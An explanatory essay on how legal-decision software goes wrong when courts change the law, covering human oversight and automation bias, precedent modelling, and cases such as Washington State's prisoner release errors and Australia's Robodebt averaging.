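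These figures are hard to compare with Dijkstra's. Many participants who did not change their prediction may already have agreed with the algorithm, and some of the judges would have made the recommended decision without it. The tools also predict what a defendant will do, and a judge has more reason to doubt such a prediction in an individual case than to doubt a benefit calculation that appears to follow from a statute.

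Frequent overrides are useful only if people override the advice in the right cases. *Man and machine* reports that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a convict's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when a sentence would depart from the algorithm's advice. In another study, of only 62 judges, some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked, but others did worse than it.

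### Warnings, explanations and accountability

Warnings are the easiest remedy to provide and probably the least effective. In 2024 ChatGPT displayed a notice that it "can make mistakes" and advised users to check important information. Schneiders and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because people must read the warning, understand it and act on it, and users rarely read the legal terms of online services. A general warning also doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so users can either check everything, which defeats the purpose of the software, or carry on as before. A specific warning, such as "the law on this point changed in March", would be far more useful, but anyone able to write it could usually correct the software's rule instead.

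The evidence on whether explanations help people reject wrong advice is mixed, and the kind of explanation seems to matter. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied more on wrong recommendations when they were told how the AI reached its answer. They also cite more recent work showing that people can rely less on mistakes when an explanation gives them the evidence to check the answer. They designed their assistant's citations to let users check answers in this way.

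When legal-decision software prints the chain of rules behind a decision, it is explaining its own reasoning. If one of the rules is outdated, the chain still looks complete, and it might be more persuasive than a bare answer. An explanation would expose the problem only if it led the user to something outside the program, such as the current text of the statute with the date of its last amendment. Even then, the user would miss a change made by a court, because the text of the statute would be the same.

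It may help more to have officials record their own decision before they see the program's. In two experiments with simulated criminal cases, participants judged defendants and received wrong advice from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own view. The advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly when it came first. Recording a separate decision in every case would use up most of the time that the software saves, but an agency could do it for a random sample and learn how often its staff and its software disagree. The method works only if the officials know the current law, since an official who remembers the old rule will agree with a program that contains it.

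Researchers have also proposed making people accountable, for instance by telling them before they decide that they will have to justify the decision. The effect probably depends on what they have to justify. Many offices require a written reason for departing from the software's output but not for accepting it, which gives busy employees a good reason to accept. If employees had to justify a sample of both kinds of decision, accepting would no longer be the safe choice. But having to justify a decision does not teach officials the current law, and an official who sincerely believes the old rule still applies can justify a wrong decision.

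### Does human oversight work?

Many governments rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents that call for human oversight, 23 of them enacted or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, while others require a person to make the final decision or require the human review to be "meaningful". Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm produces a particular decision, such as when a judge considers whether to follow a risk score.

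Green argues that these policies expect people to do things that most research suggests they cannot do reliably. The policies rarely cite evidence that people can, and when they do refer to research, they usually mention the danger that people will rely on the algorithm too much. Green also argues that the presence of a reviewer makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, so an agency may use one it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision.

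Time pressure makes people more likely to accept wrong advice from software. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as telling the *Financial Times* that human overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review. The four minutes per case in Los Angeles fit that description, although the reviewers there were checking creditors, not software.

In the Los Angeles experiment, people working with the assistant did better than people without it, and on most requirements slightly better than the assistant alone. This does not refute the empirical step in Green's argument, because he does not claim that oversight can never work. He proposes that agencies be required to justify in writing their decision to use an algorithm, including evidence that the planned human oversight is effective, and that the public be able to review the justification before the algorithm goes into use. An experiment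 like that of Worledge and colleagues is the kind of evidence he asks for, though few agencies have anything comparable.

A better objection is that much of the debate concerns predictions. Ten of Green's 41 documents relate to two controversial kinds of risk assessment, in criminal justice and child protection. A reviewer can look up whether a benefit rule is still in force but not whether a defendant will commit another crime, so oversight of legal-decision software should in principle be easier. In practice, a reviewer has no reason to check the rule when the case is routine and the result is plausible.

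Green's alternative doesn't account for changes in the law either. An agency could present excellent evidence, get public approval and begin with a correct rule set, and a rule could still become outdated the following year. Besides approval before adoption, the software would need some review whenever the law changes.

### When nobody has a decision to make

All these remedies assume that a person could decide differently. The Dutch housing system posted letters without anyone reading them first, so a warning or a better explanation would have changed nothing. Its errors did not come from automation bias, because the process was designed to rely on the software.

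The same kind of reliance can exist in an office where employees review the software's results. An employee may have an "approve" button but no authority to change the result, or may have the authority but a quota that allows only thirty seconds per case. Default settings can also take the place of a person's decision. In the Los Angeles experiment, after ten minutes the website marked every requirement that a student had not finished as satisfied. That was reasonable for an experiment, but in a real office it would produce approvals that no one had considered whenever employees ran out of time.

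When an employee notices a wrong result, the remedy depends on whether they can correct it. If they can but usually don't, training, accountability or a different order of work may help. If they can't, the agency has to change the process or correct the rule. Override rates alone can't distinguish these two problems, since a rate close to zero could mean that staff trust the software, that they have no practical way to disagree with it, or that it is nearly always right.

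### Reliance and delay in numbers

This invented example compares the effects of making staff more careful and correcting an outdated rule sooner. Suppose an agency uses a program to help make 100,000 decisions a year, and a change in the law on 1 January makes one of the program's rules outdated. The rule governs 2% of cases and now gives the wrong result in all of them. Staff accept 90% of the program's outputs.

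The outdated rule then affects 2,000 cases a year, and staff accept the wrong result in 1,800 of them. If the agency halves the acceptance rate to 45%, there are 900 wrong decisions. If it leaves the acceptance rate alone but corrects the rule after one month, only a twelfth of the 2,000 cases are affected, and staff accept 90% of those, which makes 150 wrong decisions. In general:

```
wrong decisions = 100,000 × 2% × acceptance rate × months until correction / 12
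```

Staff would have to reject the program's result in 92.5% of the affected cases to get down to 150 through vigilance alone. Accepting half as many of these results throughout the year achieves only as much as correcting the rule after six months.

The calculation assumes that cases arrive evenly through the year, that the correction works immediately, and that nobody reopens earlier decisions. It also assumes that staff who override the program always decide correctly. The last assumption is generous and makes a large difference. Suppose instead that staff who override the program are wrong in 2% of cases, whether or not the outdated rule is involved, and that they accept right and wrong outputs at the same rate. The program's other rules are all correct.

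| Acceptance rate | Rule corrected after | Wrong decisions if overriding staff are always right | Wrong decisions if overriding staff err in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 months | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| 45% | 12 months | 900 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 1 month | 150 | 350 |
| 45% | 1 month | 75 | 1,175 |

Halving how often these more realistic staff accept the program's advice does not change the total number of errors. They avoid 900 of the program's errors but make 900 more of their own, because they now decide 55,000 cases themselves instead of 10,000. Once the agency has corrected the rule, the extra scepticism leads to more errors overall. People who cannot tell when a program is wrong would do better to always follow whichever is more accurate, the program or their own judgment, than to switch between them.

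Real staff fall somewhere between the two columns. The law students in Los Angeles rejected wrong recommendations more often than right ones, so they gained from the assistant. A real program would also make other mistakes that people could catch, so the example does not justify removing those people.

Staff who override the program can also shorten the delay. At an acceptance rate of 90%, they would reject about 17 of the 167 wrong results in January. Those 17 would be hard to notice if the agency recorded only the total number of overrides, which would be more than 800. Recording which rule each override concerned would show 17 objections to the same rule in one month, which might prompt someone to check the law.

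## How does a court ruling make a correct rule set wrong?

When several employees object to the same rule, someone may compare it with the statute and find that the two still match word for word. If a court has since interpreted the statute differently, they can learn that the program is out of date only by reading the judgment. Some rulings require only a small edit, while others require new questions, new definitions, or a person to take over part of the decision.

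### An exception for solicitors

In the early 1950s New Zealand's income tax statute required "every person" to supply any information or document that the tax commissioner demanded and considered relevant. Tyree, in *The DataLex Project*, uses this provision to show why literal translation is risky. He was one of a group of Australian academics who built expert systems for lawyers in the 1980s. In plain words, his rule before and after a court ruled on the provision is:

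```
Before:
x must supply what the commissioner demands
if x is a person

After:
x must supply what the commissioner demands
if x is a person
and x is not a solicitor
```

The Court of Appeal made the ruling in October 1953, in *Commissioner of Inland Revenue v West-Walker* (reported in 1954). The commissioner had demanded a client's books and documents from a solicitor. The court decided, by four votes to one, that the solicitor could withhold anything protected by solicitor-client privilege unless the client agreed to release it. This privilege is a centuries-old common-law protection for confidential legal advice.

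Tyree's second rule is therefore too broad. *The Solicitor's Privilege of Non-Disclosure of Clients' Communications* (1953), a summary of the judgments in the *New Zealand Law Journal*, reports that Justice Hay refused to exempt solicitors as a class. Justice North saw great difficulty in limiting the words "every person", partly because solicitors also hold papers outside the privilege. It does not cover documents that already existed for some other reason, or communications that are themselves part of a crime. A closer encoding looks at the document as well as the person:

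```
x must supply document d
if x is a person who has d
and the commissioner demands d and considers it relevant
and either d is not privileged or the client agrees to release it
```

The difference appears when the rules are run on a few people and documents.

| Person and document | Literal rule | Tyree's rule | What the judges decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper, the shop's sales ledger | Must supply | Must supply | Must supply |
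| Solicitor, records of her own income | Must supply | Exempt | Must supply |
| Solicitor, a client's letter asking for tax advice | Must supply | Exempt | May refuse unless the client agrees |
| Solicitor's typist, a copy of that letter | Must supply | Must supply | Left open |

The closer encoding would let the typist refuse, because it applies no matter who holds the privileged letter. But the defendant was a solicitor, and the judges decided only whether a solicitor could refuse. A programmer who followed that decision strictly would make the exception depend on x being a solicitor, and the typist would then have to hand over a letter that her employer could withhold. Justice Gresson thought the court did not need to define the scope of the privilege. Justice North's reasoning favours the typist, since he accepted that the privilege would fail if the commissioner could get the same information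 from the client. A lawyer would probably tell the typist to refuse, but would be relying on the general law of privilege for a question the judges did not decide.

The ruling also changes what information the program needs. Under the literal rule, nobody needed to know why a document existed or whether a client had agreed to release it. Files from before the ruling may not contain those facts, so the agency can't simply run the corrected program on its old cases.

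The New Zealand Parliament later wrote the privilege into tax law with its own limits, and gave tax advisers a separate right to withhold some documents. Inland Revenue's *Tax advisor's statutory non-disclosure right narrower than legal professional privilege* (2008) reports a case where this right did not protect a list of an accountant's clients. A programmer who had generalised Tyree's exception from solicitors to "professional advisers" would have wrongly treated the list as protected.

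### Six kinds of change

The New Zealand judges added an exception. Courts also change the law in other ways, some of which affect more of a program than others.

| What the court does | What must change in the program | Is an edit to one rule enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Overrules an earlier ruling | A new rule replaces the old one | Sometimes, if the new rule needs only facts that the program already collects |
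| Adds an exception | The rule gains a condition, which needs its own definition and questions | Rarely |
| Rereads a term | The definition of the term | Yes, if the ruling covers every rule that uses the definition |
| Adds a factor to weigh | A new question, and a way to weigh the answer against everything else | No |
| Strikes a provision down | The rule goes, and someone checks every rule that relied on it | Only if no other rule relied on it |
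| Turns a fixed result into a discretion | The program stops at that point and records what a person decides | No, because the office's procedure must change too |

One ruling can do several of these things. If the US Supreme Court overruled the three-part test for student loans and adopted the looser one, programmers would have to replace a short list of conditions with a judgment about all the relevant circumstances.

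A court's new reading of a term can be hard to program correctly, even though it looks like the easiest change because a well-organised program defines each term once. Tyree points out that in English law a ruling on the words of one statute is not valid authority for the same words in another. If two statutes share a definition in the program, editing it to follow the ruling also changes results under the statute the court did not consider. Leaving the other statute alone may be wrong too. Justice Gresson noted that a section of a 1952 Act was in substantially the same terms as the one before the court. A later court would very probably have treated the two alike, but no program could have worked that out from the wording alone.

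A new definition often brings in another vague term. Popple (1990), in *Legal Expert Systems*, calls it naive to think programmers can settle what a vague term means by adding a rule for each ruling on it. Suppose a Quebec court held that a tenant is "frequently" late when the payments show disregard for the lease. The program would then need a definition of disregard, and the next ruling might define it in words that are also vague. The program could instead ask the user, but Popple considers that satisfactory only if the user is a legal expert.

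A new factor is hard to express as a rule, because a rule's condition is either met or not. If a court tells a benefit office to consider illness before it cuts someone's payment, a programmer might add the condition "and the claimant is not ill". Every ill claimant would then avoid the cut, although the court only required the office to consider their illness.

When a court strikes down a provision, deleting the matching rule can make the program's decisions worse. The British Nationality Act program treated anything it could not prove as false, and other rule-based systems do the same. Suppose a statute pays a benefit to foreigners with "qualifying residence", and a court strikes down the definition of that term as too strict. If the programmer deletes the definition, the program can no longer prove that anyone has qualifying residence, so it rejects every foreigner who applies. Someone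 has to decide what the law requires in the meantime and encode that.

A ruling may be most disruptive when it gives officials a new discretion. In an office that uses decision support, the program can stop and pass the decision to an official. But an agency that has fully automated its process, as the Dutch housing ministry did for most applications, first has to find officials who can make the decision.

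### A reading that lasted 46 days

A ruling can also be short-lived. England's Domestic Violence and Matrimonial Proceedings Act 1976 allowed county courts to order a violent man out of the home he shared with a woman, even if they lived as husband and wife without being married. After the Act came into force in June 1977, county court judges at first followed its plain words and granted these orders.

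The House of Lords' *Davis v Johnson* (1978) sets out the disagreement that followed. On what Lord Diplock called the narrower reading, the Act gave people quicker ways to enforce rights they already had. On the broader reading, it also gave them new rights. The difference comes to one condition:

```
Broader reading:
a county court can order the man to leave the home
if he and the woman live together as husband and wife

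Narrower reading:
the same, and
the order protects a legal right that the woman already had
```

On 13 October 1977, in *B v B* (1977), three judges of the Court of Appeal unanimously adopted the narrower reading. The man was the sole tenant, so it remained arguable that a woman whose own name was on the lease had a right the court could protect. A week later, in *Cantliff v Jenkins* (1977), the couple were joint tenants. Three other judges said that they could not distinguish the case from *B v B* and had to follow it, and that they agreed with it. A programmer who had encoded the narrower reading after *B v B* would then have had to add that a joint tenancy was not enough.

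The rulings caused an outcry, and the Court of Appeal assembled five judges to reconsider them in the case of Jennifer Davis, a joint tenant whose partner had threatened to kill her. On 28 November, 46 days after *B v B*, four of the five favoured the broader reading. Three of them thought they were free to apply it, but the fourth, Lord Justice Goff, dissented because the court normally has to follow its own earlier rulings.

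The House of Lords, then the highest court, settled the matter on 9 March 1978. All five judges agreed that the Court of Appeal should have followed its own rulings, but a majority adopted the broader reading anyway. Lord Diplock, who preferred the narrower one, counted eight appellate judges on each side over those five months, so a program that counted judges' opinions would have reported a tie. He nevertheless accepted that "the section means what a majority of this House declares it means".

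A program that nobody had updated since the summer of 1977 would have been wrong for 46 days and then right again. If it had been updated promptly after *B v B* but never again, it would have been wrong from 28 November onwards. Prompt updating helps only if it continues, and an agency that learns of a contested ruling may do well to mark the rule as unsettled.

The House of Lords' decision in *Davis v Johnson* did not settle every question about the section. Ten weeks later, in *Spindlow v Spindlow* (1978), the Court of Appeal had to consider whether a county court could exclude a man from the home when there had been no serious physical violence but the children needed somewhere to live. One side relied on passages from the Lords' speeches in *Davis*.

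### Why a ruling reaches into the past

A statute normally takes effect on a date that the legislature chooses. A court decides a dispute about events that have already happened, so it has to apply its ruling to the past. The traditional explanation is that judges declare what the law already was. Justice Gresson held in *West-Walker* that the statute had left the privilege untouched, so the literal rule had been wrong since Parliament enacted that version of the section in 1948. Tyree says the decision did not greatly surprise lawyers who knew the field, but for five years nobody could have been certain of it. Legislatures sometimes backdate statutes, though, and some courts can limit a ruling to future cases.

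This matters for how a program stores old rules. Suppose someone asks whether a county court could have excluded a joint tenant from his home on 1 November 1977. The answer was no on that day, but by April 1978 the answer for that same day was yes. The House of Lords had by then decided what the Act meant, and the Act had been in force since June 1977.

A program that gives each rule a start date and an end date would store the narrower reading as valid from 13 October to 28 November, and would still answer no in April. That method is correct for a repealed statute, which usually still governs events from its own time, but it fails for a reading that a court has rejected. The program has to record both which events a rule governs and when people accepted it as the law. It also has to keep the rejected reading, because an auditor may need it to understand why a judge refused an order in November.

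A court ruling can also undo a decision already issued, as happened in Ms Davis's own case. According to the Court of Appeal's *Davis v Johnson* (1977), a county court ordered her partner out of their flat in October 1977. He left, and she returned from an overcrowded refuge with their small daughter. After the rulings in *B v B* and *Cantliff v Jenkins*, the county court withdrew the order, he moved back in, and she went back to the refuge. She then had to appeal to get the order restored.

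Once the time for an appeal has run out, a decision usually stands even if a later ruling shows that it was wrong, unless a statute lets the agency or the person affected reopen it. Agencies and courts normally apply the new interpretation to pending applications and appeals. If a decision set up a continuing arrangement, such as a monthly benefit or an order to stay out of a flat, someone can ask to change it for the future.

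When a court ruling also applies to past decisions, an agency cannot undo the errors just by correcting its program quickly. The hypothetical agency with the outdated rule made 1,800 wrong decisions a year. If a court rejects such a rule three years after the program went into use, the agency will already have made 5,400 wrong decisions, even if it corrects the program the same day. Somebody then has to find those decisions and determine which ones the law allows the agency to reopen.

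### Storing the rulings instead of rules

A program can also store the rulings themselves and compare each new case with them. *SHYSTER and the Authorization of Copyright Infringement* (Popple, 1992) describes a program that did this for the Australian law on when someone has "authorised" another person's breach of copyright, a term the statute did not define. Popple recorded ten leading cases as answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the accused could have prevented the breach. The program looked for the most similar earlier cases and built an argument from them for a likely result. The ten cases represented the law as of 1984, the date of the textbook he used, so that he could test the program on later cases.

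Adding a ruling to such a program seems simple, since nobody has to rewrite a rule. But a new case can alter the comparison for every later user. The program gave more weight to questions that courts had answered almost uniformly:

```
weight = 1 / (p × (1 − p))
where p is the share of cases in which the answer was yes
```

In all ten cases, the accused had taken no reasonable steps to avoid the breach. That made p zero and the question's weight infinite, so the program treated anyone who had taken such steps as infinitely different from all ten. Adding one case in which the accused had taken reasonable steps would raise p to 1/11 and lower the weight to 12.1, close to another question's weight of 11.1.

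The program also could not account for overruling. A programmer could record which court had decided each case, but the 1992 version did not use this information. An overruled decision would have stayed in the collection beside the decision that overruled it, and the program might have relied on whichever was more similar to the user's facts.

### Precedents as priorities between factors

Researchers have worked out more exactly when earlier cases force the result of a new one. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, set out an influential model by John Horty. It describes a case as a set of factors, each of which favours one side. In a dispute over trade secrets, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant obtained the secret by deception, and it helps the defendant if the information was available elsewhere. A judge who decides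 a case shows which factors outweigh which:

```
If a court decided for one side because of factors R,
despite opposing factors O,
then R, or R with more added, outweighs O, or any part of O
```

Suppose a plaintiff won because the defendant used deception, even though the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders. If a later case has the same facts except that the plaintiff told nobody, that plaintiff must win too, because the defence is weaker. But if a defendant bribed an employee to get the secret of a product that anyone could reverse-engineer, the later judge can decide either way, because the first judge did not weigh those factors against each other.

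A collection of cases, or case base, is consistent if it never implies both that one set of factors outweighs another and that the second outweighs the first. Horty's model starts with a consistent case base and requires each new decision to keep it consistent. The model reasonably describes a judge who follows precedent, but a court that overrules a case creates the conflict that the model excludes.

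*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example with two cases. In both, the plaintiff had protected a secret and the product could be reverse-engineered. In the first, the plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, and won. In the second, the plaintiff had disclosed nothing and the defendant had used deception, but the defendant won. The second plaintiff lost despite having the stronger case. If a new case combines all these factors, the first decision requires the plaintiff to win and the second requires the defendant to win.

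The facts alone cannot resolve this, so the three researchers add the date of each decision and the rank of the court. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, had already worked out a procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Collect the earlier decisions that are relevant and come from a court whose rulings bind the present one.
2. Remove any that a court with the power to do so has since overruled.
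3. Remove any that the present court itself decided per incuriam, which here means against a precedent that it should have followed.
4. Follow the latest remaining decision of the highest court.

The English injunction cases make a good test, if one assumes that all of them are relevant to one another. The procedure gives these answers for a woman in Ms Davis's position:

| Date of the new case | Court that decides it | Decision it must follow | Can the court exclude the man? |
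|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1977 | County court | *Cantliff v Jenkins* | No |
| 1 January 1978 | County court | Court of Appeal in *Davis v Johnson* | Yes |
| 1 January 1978 | Court of Appeal | *Cantliff v Jenkins* | No |
| 1 April 1978 | Either | House of Lords in *Davis v Johnson* | Yes |

In the model, the two courts reach opposite answers on the same facts in January 1978. The Court of Appeal must disregard its own November decision because that decision went against its earlier precedents. A county court cannot disregard a higher court's decision, so it must follow the most recent ruling. A program with a single national rule for these orders would therefore have been wrong for one of the courts, whichever reading it contained.

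English law was less definite than the model. The House of Lords repeated a rule from 1944 that lets the Court of Appeal choose between two of its own conflicting decisions. It also limited the per incuriam exception to narrow circumstances, such as when nobody had told the earlier court about a relevant statute. Lord Diplock feared that if the Court of Appeal could depart from its own rulings, the Act's meaning would depend on which judges sat. The model is probably still close enough to show a programmer that the rule was unsettled.

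Di Florio and colleagues also describe how an overruled case can come back into force. If a court ignored a binding precedent when it overruled the case, the overruling fails and the case applies again. Whether the court ignored a binding precedent depends on what other courts had overruled by the date of its decision, so a later ruling does not excuse it. Similarly, the House of Lords said that the Court of Appeal had read the Act correctly but had no right to depart from its precedents when it did. Because an overruled case can apply again, there is good reason not to delete it from a program.

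The work is theoretical and is meant as a basis for future tools to check software that predicts court decisions. Someone has to specify for the model which cases are relevant to which, and in 1977 that was one of the points in dispute. The judges in *Cantliff v Jenkins* saw no relevant difference from *B v B*, but Lord Diplock thought there was one. Describing the courts also takes judgment. The 2024 version treats the UK Supreme Court as normally bound by its own decisions, and the 2025 version treats it as free to depart from them. The Court's practice lies between the two, so programmers can reasonably encode it either way.

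### When the law drifts

The law can also change without any single ruling that a programmer could look up, as when successive judges each give slightly more weight to one circumstance until it decides most cases. Rissland and Friedman (1995), in *Detecting Change in Legal Concepts*, looked for such drift in American bankruptcy cases about whether a debtor had acted in good faith. They used a computer to build a decision tree, a branching series of questions that leads to a result. They added the cases in date order and measured how much the tree changed as new ones came in. A large change in the tree suggests that the legal concept is shifting. Because the method needs a run of decided cases, it would react late to a single ruling like *B v B*, which immediately changed what county courts could order.

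After someone notices a change in the law, the program must still be updated, which can involve the old cases as well as the new one. Henderson and Bench-Capon, in *Dynamic Arguments in a Case Law Domain*, criticise methods that ignore the order in which courts decided their cases. They follow the American legal scholar Edward Levi, who showed that later decisions often make lawyers reinterpret earlier ones, so a feature of a case can gain or lose importance years after the judgment.

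*Describing the Development of Case Law* (Henderson and Bench-Capon, 2019) applies this idea to American cases on when police may search a car, and especially luggage in it, without a warrant. For some years it mattered whether the police suspected the car in general or only a particular suitcase in it. The US Supreme Court abandoned that distinction in 1991. A program built in the 1980s would have asked its users about the distinction in every such case, while one built in the 1970s might not have recorded it. To keep either program current, someone would have had to reread the earlier judgments and describe them again in terms of what the court now considered important.

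## What happened when courts ruled and the software did not correctly follow?

Software can keep producing unlawful results after a court ruling for four reasons. Nobody may tell the people who maintain the software about the ruling, or a programmer may code it wrongly. Managers may put off a repair that they know they need. The agency may also decline to apply the ruling to anyone besides the person who won.

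Three cases, from Washington State, Australia and Britain, have records detailed enough for a reader to tell these reasons apart. All three failures were serious enough to cause an inquiry or a major lawsuit, so they can't show how often agencies follow rulings correctly.

### Washington State's prison sentences

Prisoners in Washington State can shorten their sentences through good behaviour and approved work or study. This reduction, usually called good time, is limited to a third of the sentence for most crimes and to 10 or 15% for some serious ones. Since 1995 the state has also imposed extra time, known as an enhancement, for certain crimes, such as five years on top of a robbery sentence for using a gun. Prisoners have to serve enhancements in full. People awaiting trial in a county jail can also earn good time, and the state's Department of Corrections has to account for all of this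 when it calculates a release date.

A prisoner named King had a base sentence of 190 months and an enhancement of 60 months. He had spent 287 days in jail and earned 57 days of good time there. He lost those 57 days because the department counted jail time towards the enhancement first, and an enhancement earns no good time. In July 2002 the Washington Supreme Court ruled in *In re King* that this was wrong. The department now had to count jail time towards the base sentence and start the enhancement when the prisoner arrived in state prison, according to the *Investigative Report* (2016) by two former federal prosecutors at the law firm Yarmuth Wilsdon, who investigated the case for the governor. The report dates the ruling to 3 July, while the department's *"Good Time" Compliance Timeline* gives 2 July.

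The responsible officials learned of the ruling immediately. On 3 July a state lawyer warned the head of the department that staff might have to recalculate hundreds or thousands of sentences individually, because the computer probably could not apply the new rule to everyone. The records manager requested a programming change on 25 July, and the programmers had most likely made it by March 2003.

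Their new formula applied only half of the ruling. It subtracted the good time earned in jail from the base sentence, but still counted the jail days towards the enhancement. That left too many days in the base sentence, and the program awarded prison good time on all of them. Yarmuth Wilsdon gives the example of someone with a base sentence of 1,490 days who spent 138 days in jail and earned 69 days of good time there.

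| Step | Correct formula | Department's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Base sentence | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| Minus days spent in jail | 138 | 0 |
| Minus good time from jail | 69 | 69 |
| Balance of the base sentence | 1,283 | 1,421 |
| Prison good time, one third of the balance | 427.67 | 473.67 |
| Total good time | 496.67 | 542.67 |
| Jail days that shorten the enhancement instead | 0 | 138 |
| Days to serve in prison, besides the full enhancement | 855.33 | 809.33 |

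The correct total of good time is exactly a third of the base sentence, which is the legal maximum. The department's formula gives 36.4%, and the prisoner leaves 46 days early. For anyone who earns all the good time available, the error comes to:

```
days early = good-time rate × days spent in jail
```

Here that is a third of 138 days. The jail had already given the prisoner good time for those days, and the program added it again. The error was therefore larger for prisoners who had waited longer in jail. Prisoners without an enhancement were unaffected, because their jail days could only count towards the base sentence.

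Staff who checked the dates by hand would have found nothing wrong, since they would have used the same formula. In October 2007 a state lawyer noted that the department counted jail days towards the enhancement first. She asked why it then credited good time against the base sentence, since prisoners cannot earn good time while serving an enhancement, but she did not see that this affected release dates. The department replaced its whole computer system in August 2008 and carried the same formula over to the new one. Simply comparing each prisoner's total good time with the legal maximum would have exposed the fault. Washington State Department of Corrections' *Good Time Compliance Computation Q&A* (2015) gives that maximum as 33% of the base sentence.

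A stabbing victim's family were the first people to check the program's calculation. In December 2012 the victim's father asked why the attacker would leave prison so soon. The program had set the release for 5 February 2013. The family had made its own calculation and was right to object, because the correct date was 22 March.

### Why a known fault waited three years

The department understood the problem by 7 December 2012 but did not correct the program until 12 January 2016. The delay began with legal advice. That day, the lawyer who had asked the question in 2007 recommended recalculating this one prisoner's sentence by hand and waiting for the programmers to deal with the others. She reasoned that a few more months would make little difference after ten years of early releases, and that the matter was less urgent because no court had forced it on the department. Cornfield (2016), in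 *Internal review sheds light on role of AG in early release of prisoners*, reports that the Attorney General's Office later reviewed its own advice and concluded that it had been right in 2002, when it told the department to expect to calculate sentences by hand until the computers were ready, but wrong in 2012.

The lawyer had wanted to spare staff from recalculating hundreds of sentences, but few were urgent. The records manager soon had a list of 2,786 prisoners with sentences of this kind, of whom only 25 were due to leave in January, 23 in February and 31 in March. Simple sentences took five to ten minutes to recalculate, and complicated ones took up to most of a day. Two clerks could have recalculated all 79 in time, even if every one had been complicated.

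The programming looked like a small job too. The programmer and the tester estimated that it would take 36 hours in total. The records manager requested it on 27 December and marked it "ASAP", but the IT group released changes in batches about every eight weeks and scheduled this one for September 2013. It then postponed the change 16 times. The manager who made most of these decisions rarely recorded a reason and could not give the investigators one. He told them that the analyst who shouted loudest usually got their request done first.

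The way the IT group classified faults may also have mattered. It called a fault a defect if the software failed to meet its written requirements. If the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong, the group treated the correction as an improvement. Correcting the King formula counted as an improvement, since the program calculated exactly what the department had asked for. In February 2014 the manager lowered its severity from "serious" to "moderate", and he later said that a new policy gave all such improvements the same rating. The investigators found a draft of that policy but could not tell whether it had ever taken effect. An agency that sorts repairs this way will tend to rank legal errors low, because software can apply the wrong law and still meet its written requirements.

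Staff marked the repair as finished in November 2013 and again in May 2015, but it was unfinished both times. The contractor's usual programmer worked on it in late 2013 and then moved on to other tasks. When he took more than six months' leave in 2015, nobody asked the contractor for a replacement. The records manager did not press much harder because she believed a committee was setting priorities, but that committee had stopped operating. Work resumed in November 2015 only because a new head of IT asked colleagues what they needed. The repair then took the programmer about 307 hours instead of the 20 he had estimated, and it failed its first tests.

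Budget cuts after 2008 had left the department with fewer staff, and six people served as head of IT between December 2012 and August 2015. The legislature also kept changing the sentencing laws, which required a constant stream of other corrections. Yarmuth Wilsdon found no malice and accepted that these pressures may have made the delay worse. But in the summer of 2013, while the repair was waiting, records staff audited jail good time for every sentence under a new statute. They had to finish by 1 September so that eligible prisoners could leave early enough to produce the savings the state expected. The audit instructions did not mention the King error. The department could evidently review sentences on a large scale when it had a deadline and a financial reason to meet it.

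The department counted as many as 2,176 people who may have left prison early between July 2002 and December 2011, but estimated that up to a quarter of them might not have, for example because they had lost good time for misbehaviour. Another 1,137 left early between then and 15 December 2015, which brings the total to between roughly 2,750 and 3,300. Pacholke (2016), as head of the department, told the state senate in *Sentencing Recalculation* that the prisoners potentially affected made up about 3% of all releases since 2002. The Associated Press reported at least two deaths linked to the early releases.

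### Robodebt and the tribunal

The agency running Australia's Robodebt scheme kept using the scheme's rule for about three years after tribunal members began to reject it. The rule was not strictly outdated, because it had never matched the law.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how software calculated overpayments of benefits. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, and their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services used a program that took a person's income over a longer period from tax records and spread it evenly across the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, the program calculated an overpayment, and the department demanded the money back unless the person supplied further information.

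Suppose a woman earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$16,900 for the year, which the program averages to A$650 a fortnight. It then treats her as having concealed A$650 in each fortnight she was on benefits, and bills her for benefits to which she was entitled. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

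People could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal agencies' decisions. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten, a minister in the next government and a political opponent of the governments that ran the scheme, dates the first tribunal decisions that questioned averaging to 2016. The official inquiry supports his account of what happened next, finding in a passage quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging. The department also did not appeal. A person who won no longer owed the debt, but the program kept calculating everyone else's debts the same way.

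There is a respectable legal argument for applying a tribunal decision only to the person whose case it decided. The Australian tribunal re-examined the facts of a single case and could replace the agency's decision with a better one, but it was not a court, and under the Australian constitution only courts can conclusively settle what a federal statute means. One member's decision did not bind the next, so two members could answer the same legal question differently, and an agency could not have followed both. First-tier hearings on benefits were informal, and usually nobody from the agency attended. If every decision had bound the agency, a single member who had heard only one side could have changed the rule for hundreds of thousands of people. This argument does not apply when Parliament changes the statute, as it did in the later jobseeker case.

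However, this is a reason to appeal. If the department thought a decision was wrong, it could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, and from there to the Federal Court on a question of law, which would have settled the issue for everyone. An agency has some justification for continuing its practice while an appeal is pending, particularly if it stops collecting the disputed money. It has no such justification if it repeatedly loses on the same point, accepts each loss and carries on.

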